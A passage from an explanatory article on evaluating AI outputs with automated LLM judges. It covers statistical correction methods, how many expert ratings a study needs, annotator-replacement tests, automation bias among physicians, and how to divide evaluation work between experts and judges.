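Expert ratings vary from one output to another, and the judge's ratings can predict part of that variation. For a correlation of *r*, the predictable share is *r*². The judge has rated thousands of outputs, so there is almost no uncertainty about the average of the predictable part. The experts' sample only has to settle the rest, a share of 1 − *r*². With plenty of judge ratings:

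equivalent number of expert ratings = actual number / (1 − *r*²)

| Correlation between judge and experts | Squared correlation | What 200 expert ratings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 220 |
| 0.49 | 0.24 | 264 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 392 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 1,053 |

A mediocre judge therefore saves very little, while improving an already good one can save a lot.

Divekar's results at Amazon are typical of a moderately good automated judge. Divekar estimated how many of the first four results of a shopping search were relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding the larger Claude model's judgments of 60,000 searches cut it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would give on their own. Those judgments cost $946, but 3,000 judged searches worked nearly as well and would have cost about $47 at the same price per search.

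In a second test, experts spent two hours labelling 100 searches to compare three versions of a search system. The corrected estimates ranked the versions in the same order as a later trial with real shoppers. The automated judge alone could not tell the versions apart because it inflated all three scores by similar amounts.

### How many expert ratings are needed

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this reasoning into a way to plan a study. A team first decides how many expert ratings it would need without a judge. If that number is *n*\*, and the judge rates *N* outputs, the experts need to rate only:

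*n* = (1 − *r*²) / (1/*n*\* − *r*²/*N*)

Suppose a team needs the precision of *n* = 200 expert ratings and the squared correlation, *r*², is 0.70. If the judge rates 2,000 outputs, 65 expert ratings are enough. If the team can get 100 expert ratings, the judge needs to rate about 400 outputs. However many outputs the judge rates, the experts must rate at least *n*(1 − *r*²), which is 60 here.

The judge in the earlier example has a squared correlation of 0.24, so the same precision takes about 152 expert ratings. The team saves 48 ratings, or eight hours at ten minutes each. That is worthwhile if the judge is already running, but perhaps not if someone has to spend a week building it. Kim points out that even a judge that agrees only weakly with experts saves some ratings.

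Experts should rate a larger share of the outputs on which the judge predicts their ratings poorly. In Kim's example, the judge rates 500 outputs of a type on which its squared correlation with the experts is 0.8 and 500 of a type on which it is 0.3. The most efficient plan has experts rate 33 of the first type and 61 of the second, 94 in all. Sampling both types at the same rate would take about 101 by the same formula. The gain from uneven sampling is usually small, and it never exceeded 13% in the cases Kim examined. A plan that concentrates on the wrong type can be far worse, requiring 195 expert ratings in the same example.

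The squared correlation has to be estimated from a pilot, and a small pilot can easily overestimate it. If that happens, the team will recruit too few experts and get a less precise answer than planned. Kim recommends using a cautiously low value.

### Correcting by the judge's error rates

An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from estimating how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. It uses the judge's sensitivity (here, the share of good outputs it passes) and specificity (the share of bad outputs it fails):

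true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the judge passed 129 of the 140 outputs that the experts passed, so its sensitivity is 0.92. It failed 31 of the 60 that the experts failed, so its specificity is 0.52. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.52 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.52 − 1), or about 72% when calculated with unrounded inputs.

That is close to the other estimates, but its standard error is about 5.8 points, so it is only as precise as an average of about 63 expert ratings. The team would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and averaging the experts' 200 ratings. The method loses precision because it uses the sample only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the experts' pass rate. It also divides by a number that gets close to zero for a poor judge, which magnifies any error.

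Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples and any imperfect judge, this method is less precise than even the simple version of prediction-powered inference. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each analysis, they used 10% of the human votes to correct the judge and estimate the win rate across all the human votes.

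| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Weighted prediction-powered inference and equivalent methods | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Correction by error rates | 0.76 to 0.96 |

An interval 0.76 wide, such as 12% to 88%, is too wide to show which model people prefer. But leaving out the correction was worse, because in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected interval did not contain the true win rate in any of 1,000 random splits of the data.

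The table doesn't include results for the human votes alone. Each analysis used only about 41 to 49 human votes, and the usual formula gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide for a plain average of that many. These judges therefore seem to have added nothing, which isn't surprising, since several were barely better than guessing.

A judge's error rates are still useful when a team can't randomly sample the outputs it cares about. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across sets of outputs, the team can measure them on one set and apply them to another with a different share of good answers. That is a big assumption, because a judge that spots crude mistakes may miss subtle ones.

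Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how often the pages cited in Google's AI summaries supported the summaries' statements, then corrected the estimate for the classifier's errors. They checked 100 statements by hand and disagreed with the classifier on 19. In 16 of those, they found support that the classifier had missed. After correction, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements. Without the hand check, their estimate would have been too low.

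### When correction fails

A correction goes wrong if the team treats a non-random sample of expert ratings as random. Suppose the judge passes 80% of all outputs, and experts rate 100 that it passed and 100 that it failed, approving 82 of the first group and 26 of the second. A plain average gives an approval rate of 54%, but the correct figure is 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 26%, or about 71%. In general, a team can weight each rating by one divided by the output's chance of being sent to an expert. This lets the team combine screening with correction, as long as it sets those chances in advance and records them.

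Weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of being selected. If experts see only flagged answers, their ratings can't show how often the judge passes a bad answer. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, prove a related result for websites that use earlier votes to choose which two models to show people next. A better judge lets the site choose fewer comparisons at random, but the random share can't fall to zero unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations, the method still cut evaluation costs by up to 53%.

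Changing the system can also invalidate a correction. In the counselling study by Kiuchi and colleagues, GPT-5.5's leniency fell from 2.22 points to 0.92 when the counsellor's prompt changed, so a correction measured on one version would have been wrong for the other. Divekar calls this kind of shift an unsolved problem, as do Chen and colleagues. The safest course is to have experts rate a fresh random sample for each new version of the system, group of users or type of question.

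If the experts are all too strict or share an outdated belief, the correction adds their error to the judge's average. One unusually strict lawyer who rated all 200 outputs would have the same effect. In HealthBench, differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, but that may not hold for a small panel.

If experts disagree at random, the corrected average is still right, but the judge saves less time. No judge can predict the random part of a rating, so the squared correlation between the judge's and an expert's ratings can't exceed the reliability of a single expert's rating. The tenancy lawyers' reliability was 0.20, so a judge could reduce the number of expert ratings needed by at most a fifth.

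Clearer questions may help more than a better judge. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about two and a half times higher when a HealthBench conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. Before paying for more ratings, the tenancy team could check whether its lawyers disagree because a question omits the tenancy's start date.

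## When can an automated judge replace people, and are experts still the right standard?

Correcting a judge's average still requires fresh expert ratings for every new version of a system. If the judge rated answers as well as a lawyer does, the tenancy team could replace a lawyer with it. The team can't tell from a kappa of 0.6 whether it does, because researchers haven't agreed on a pass mark and the lawyers don't agree perfectly with each other either.

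### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure with a yes-or-no result. At least three people and the judge rate the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The researcher then follows these steps:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the omitted person.
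3. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the judge's. A tie counts for both.
4. Lower the person's figure to allow for the higher cost of human ratings. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Use a significance test to check whether the judge's figure is above the lowered one.
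6. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose lawyers A, B and C each mark 100 answers as acceptable or not, and the team leaves out A.

| What happened | Answers | Judge at least as good as A | A at least as good as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C disagree | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B and C agree, and A and the judge give the same verdict | 60 | 60 | 60 |
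| B and C agree, and only A matches them | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| B and C agree, and only the judge matches them | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 95 |

The judge scores 0.85 and A scores 0.95. The allowance for experts lowers the score the judge has to beat to 0.75, and the judge beats it by about 2.3 standard errors, which is enough. If the counts are the same when the team leaves out B or C, the judge wins against all three lawyers and passes.

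But those counts also mean that the three lawyers were unanimous on 70 answers and that the judge contradicted them on 15 of those. A team that cares about legal accuracy might not want such a judge. The judge would have failed with the crowd workers' allowance of 0.1.

The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most, but mistakes also tend to do the most harm in the fields that need experts. Calderon and colleagues accept that researchers may choose a smaller allowance when errors would do serious harm, or require the judge to beat more than half of the people. In their experiments, almost every model passed with an allowance above 0.3 and almost none passed with one below 0.05.

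The study tested six models from 2024 on ten sets of human ratings. On nine sets, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the test that established the reputation of automated judges, although the sample there was only 120 comparisons with about two human verdicts each. Results also varied within a set. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders.

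### A version without shared annotators

The original test needs the same people to rate every item, which rules out most large rating projects. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed that requirement. It randomly draws three human ratings for each item, regardless of who gave them, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these panels of three. It then replaces one of the three ratings with the model's and calculates alpha again. It repeats this hundreds of times, drawing a new sample of items and ratings each time.

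The judge may lower agreement slightly and still pass:

allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

If people's alpha is 0.60, the allowed loss is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above about 0.56. The allowed loss is smaller where people agree more closely. The judge passes if the loss stays within the limit in at least 95% of the repeats.

Omar and colleagues advise using about 100 items. In simulations of that size, the test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the more accurate models.

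They then tested 18 models on 20 sets of ratings of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge, 95 passed (47%), though trying several methods on the same items also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed when rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating how persuasive a text was.

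One dataset contains small photographs with known labels, so the test could be checked against the truth. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. That is good evidence that the test works for simple images, but it doesn't establish that people's agreement is an equally good guide to the truth about medical or legal advice.

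The test also requires people to agree with each other at least a little. In the simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when the alpha among people was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. The tenancy lawyers, whose reliability was 0.20, would only just qualify.

### What a pass does not show

A judge can pass while missing every dangerous answer. Suppose two of the tenancy team's 100 answers give a wrong deadline for challenging an eviction, and the judge approves both. In the original test, the judge loses two points against each lawyer for these errors, and it is allowed to lose 20. A random sample of 100 answers may also contain no dangerous ones.

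Calderon and colleagues found a real case of this kind in SummEval, a set of rated news summaries. People gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the article. The small model Mistral-7B passed the test for consistency because it also gave mostly top scores, although its ratings across the whole dataset hardly correlated with people's. Giving more weight to items with rare ratings would reduce the problem. A better check for the tenancy team would be to run the judge on a separate set of dangerous answers and count how many it catches.

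A pass also applies only to the kind of output in the sample, so each new version of the agent needs a new test, just as it needs a new correction to the judge's average. A pass with the whole panel may also not hold for every group of raters in it. On the DICES safety ratings, four models passed with the whole panel, but only one passed within all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

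Finally, neither test can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the people, such as relying on a repealed rule.

### When agreement is the wrong target

Both tests use people's shared verdict as a stand-in for the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical ratings, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. A judge therefore loses points when it is right and the majority is wrong.

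Ranking automated judges by how often they agree with experts can favor the less accurate judge. Suppose the lawyers' majority verdict is right on 85 of 100 answers. An automated judge that is right on all 100 will agree with the lawyers on 85. Another that repeats ten of the lawyers' 15 mistakes and makes no others will be right on 90 but agree with the lawyers on 95.

Finding out whether this happens requires examining the disagreements. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) did so at the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of search-technology evaluations. Forty-five systems answered questions and cited passages from the web. GPT-4o and assessors trained by the US standards institute NIST each judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence.

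GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same verdict on 56% of 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage. They agreed on 72% of another 4,165 pairs, for which the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own. The two sets covered different topics, but some of the increase probably came from assessors adopting the verdict they had seen.

An independent assessor then reassessed 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the NIST assessor had disagreed. Where the NIST assessor had worked unaided, the independent assessor agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST assessor 31%. Where the NIST assessor had seen GPT-4o's verdict, the figures were 52% and 37%. In the remaining cases, the independent assessor chose the third option.

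These percentages make the gap look larger than it was, because they leave out the pairs on which GPT-4o and NIST agreed. If the independent assessor had accepted all of those, this person would have agreed with GPT-4o on about 78% of the unaided pairs and with the NIST assessors on about 70%. The independent assessor could also be wrong. Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o even more often than the independent assessor did, perhaps because language models make similar mistakes.

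The examples of errors are more convincing. People overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they remembered about a topic instead of the text. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and missed unsupported claims at the end of a sentence. The study shows that trained assessors can be a poor standard for a reading task, but not that GPT-4o knows more than experts, because questions about Taylor Swift's relationships don't require professional training.

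### Experts who miss errors

Professionals also miss errors in their own field, especially in fluent AI text. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by the medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 dealt with errors inadequately. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

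Experience only partly protects experts from wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the study shows how far advice can sway experts, but not how often it would in a clinic.

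Training in AI doesn't stop physicians from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 participants had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group could consult error-free suggestions from ChatGPT, and the other could consult suggestions with serious errors inserted. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026).

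KAUST describes the comparison group as unassisted, but those physicians had good advice available. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, gives clearer evidence that bad advice does harm, because wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved with no advice.

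Experts may also fail to improve on a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. In another trial, a model helped physicians with treatment decisions, but *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* notes that they still did no better than the model alone. Yang, in *Evaluate Human-AI Interaction*, cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

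More recently, OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 with physicians on HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 59.0 for the model and 43.7 for the doctors, who had unlimited time and access to the web. OpenAI built the test, and a rubric may reward a thorough answer over the brief one a busy doctor would write. But physicians helped set the standard, and other physicians still scored lower on it than the model. People can recognise a good answer they wouldn't have written themselves, so doctors can still be useful evaluators of a model that writes better answers than they do.

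Other evidence supports using experts. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors in India reviewed AI answers to questions about cataract surgery. They found most answers correct but changed some that didn't fit local practice, such as instructions to fast, which suit general anaesthesia but not local anaesthesia. A judge unfamiliar with the clinic could easily approve that advice.

Researchers sometimes score AI outputs on the assumption that experts are right. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies from health professionals. The researchers conclude that editing a draft may take a physician longer than writing a reply from scratch. But such a comparison could mark down a draft that differs from the real reply because it is better.

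### Can AI critiques help the experts?

A second model might make some of these errors easier to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were places where Litvak had deleted information.

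Pooling worked better here than it did for Kohli's panel of judges because Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it. A majority vote would have discarded many of those discoveries. But pooling also collects every system's false alarms. Litvak didn't measure these, so the study can't show how much time a reader would spend on mistaken criticisms.

Experts then have to decide which criticisms are right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. In several comments, scientists credited an AI reviewer with a valid point that the human reviewers had missed. But one scientist accepted three AI criticisms of a paper's data analysis while admitting to not being an expert in that kind of analysis. The criticisms may have been sound, but this scientist's approval is weak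 evidence that they were. AI critiques can help experts notice more, but they can also lead experts to judge matters outside their knowledge.

### Three possible standards

The case for giving qualified experts the final word is that they know the practices of their field and that often no better source exists. The Polish law examiners, for instance, were right to overrule GPT-4o. But their verdict was reliable because they had checked the law, and an expert who skips that step deserves less deference.

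Another position treats experts as fallible and measures their errors. A team would plant known faults to see how many each expert catches, compare experts who work independently, and look into disagreements without assuming that either side is right. This fits the evidence better, because experts' accuracy depends on how much time they have, their specialty and whether they have seen a machine's suggestion first. But it costs more, and someone still has to decide what counts as a fault.

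A third position puts outcomes and checkable facts above both experts and automated judges. A cited case that doesn't exist or a program that crashes is an error even if a panel approves it. Where such a check is possible, it should override ratings, so that a model can get credit for being right when every expert disagrees.

Outcomes are harder to use than facts. A tenant can follow good advice and still lose because the landlord has better evidence. Outcomes also take a long time to appear, and detecting small differences requires large trials. If 5% of tenants miss a deadline with their usual sources of help and 4% do with the agent, a trial would need roughly 6,700 tenants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody could run a trial that large for every new version. Experts and automated judges are therefore still needed as quicker substitutes, but a team should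 occasionally check whether the answers these judges rate highly lead to better results.

Even with a perfect record of outcomes, people would still have to decide which outcomes they prefer. An agent that refers more tenants to an advice service will give fewer wrong answers but leave more people waiting for help. A model might predict both numbers better than any lawyer can, but deciding how many delayed cases to accept to avoid one error is a value judgment, and tenants have as good a claim to be heard on it as lawyers.

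### Accountability

Accountability is another reason to involve people, even where machines are more accurate. A patient harmed by bad advice can demand an explanation from the clinician or hospital, and a regulator or court can penalise either. An automated judge can produce an explanation but can't lose a licence or pay compensation. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a study of AI use in clinical documentation, says that clinicians are entirely responsible for checking the output because models produce confident but invented content.

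The objection is that being formally responsible for errors doesn't make anyone better able to catch them. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, which tests AI-drafted letters for cancer patients, notes that supervised drafting assumes reviewers will detect every critical error, although trusting the machine may keep them from doing so. A physician who approves drafts in a hurry may give patients little protection while taking the blame for the software's mistakes. If physicians also overrule a more accurate system and are usually wrong when they do, requiring their approval makes patients worse off.

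This is a strong objection to having a person sign off on every output, but a weaker one to human accountability in general. A named person can be responsible for choosing the judge, setting the level of risk, auditing a sample and withdrawing the system if it fails. That person needs the time and authority to do those things, but doesn't need to outperform the judge on each answer.

### Dividing the work

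Several proposals therefore move people away from correcting a machine's verdicts one by one. Bousetouane's "Human-on-the-Bridge" has experts prepare reusable evaluation material before anyone tests the agent. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who only correct a model's output end up rubber-stamping it. It suggests instead that people take the lead in writing down the key facts a good answer should contain. Software then matches those facts to the responses, so nobody has to read the same point repeatedly.

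For the tenancy agent, software could check that cited cases exist, and an automated judge could search the agent's long records for missed steps. That would leave the lawyers more time for the criteria and for questions where the law is unclear. When the automated judge and a lawyer disagreed about a fact, a second lawyer could check the source without knowing which answer came from which.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, in *Position*, go further and argue that researchers should evaluate teams of people and AI instead of AI alone. The same idea can apply to the evaluators. The tenancy team could plant errors in half of a set of answers and compare the errors caught, false alarms and time taken under three arrangements: lawyers alone, the judge alone, and lawyers who give a verdict and then see the judge's criticisms. If the lawyers who saw the criticisms did no better than the judge alone,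 their time would be better spent on the criteria and the unclear points of law.
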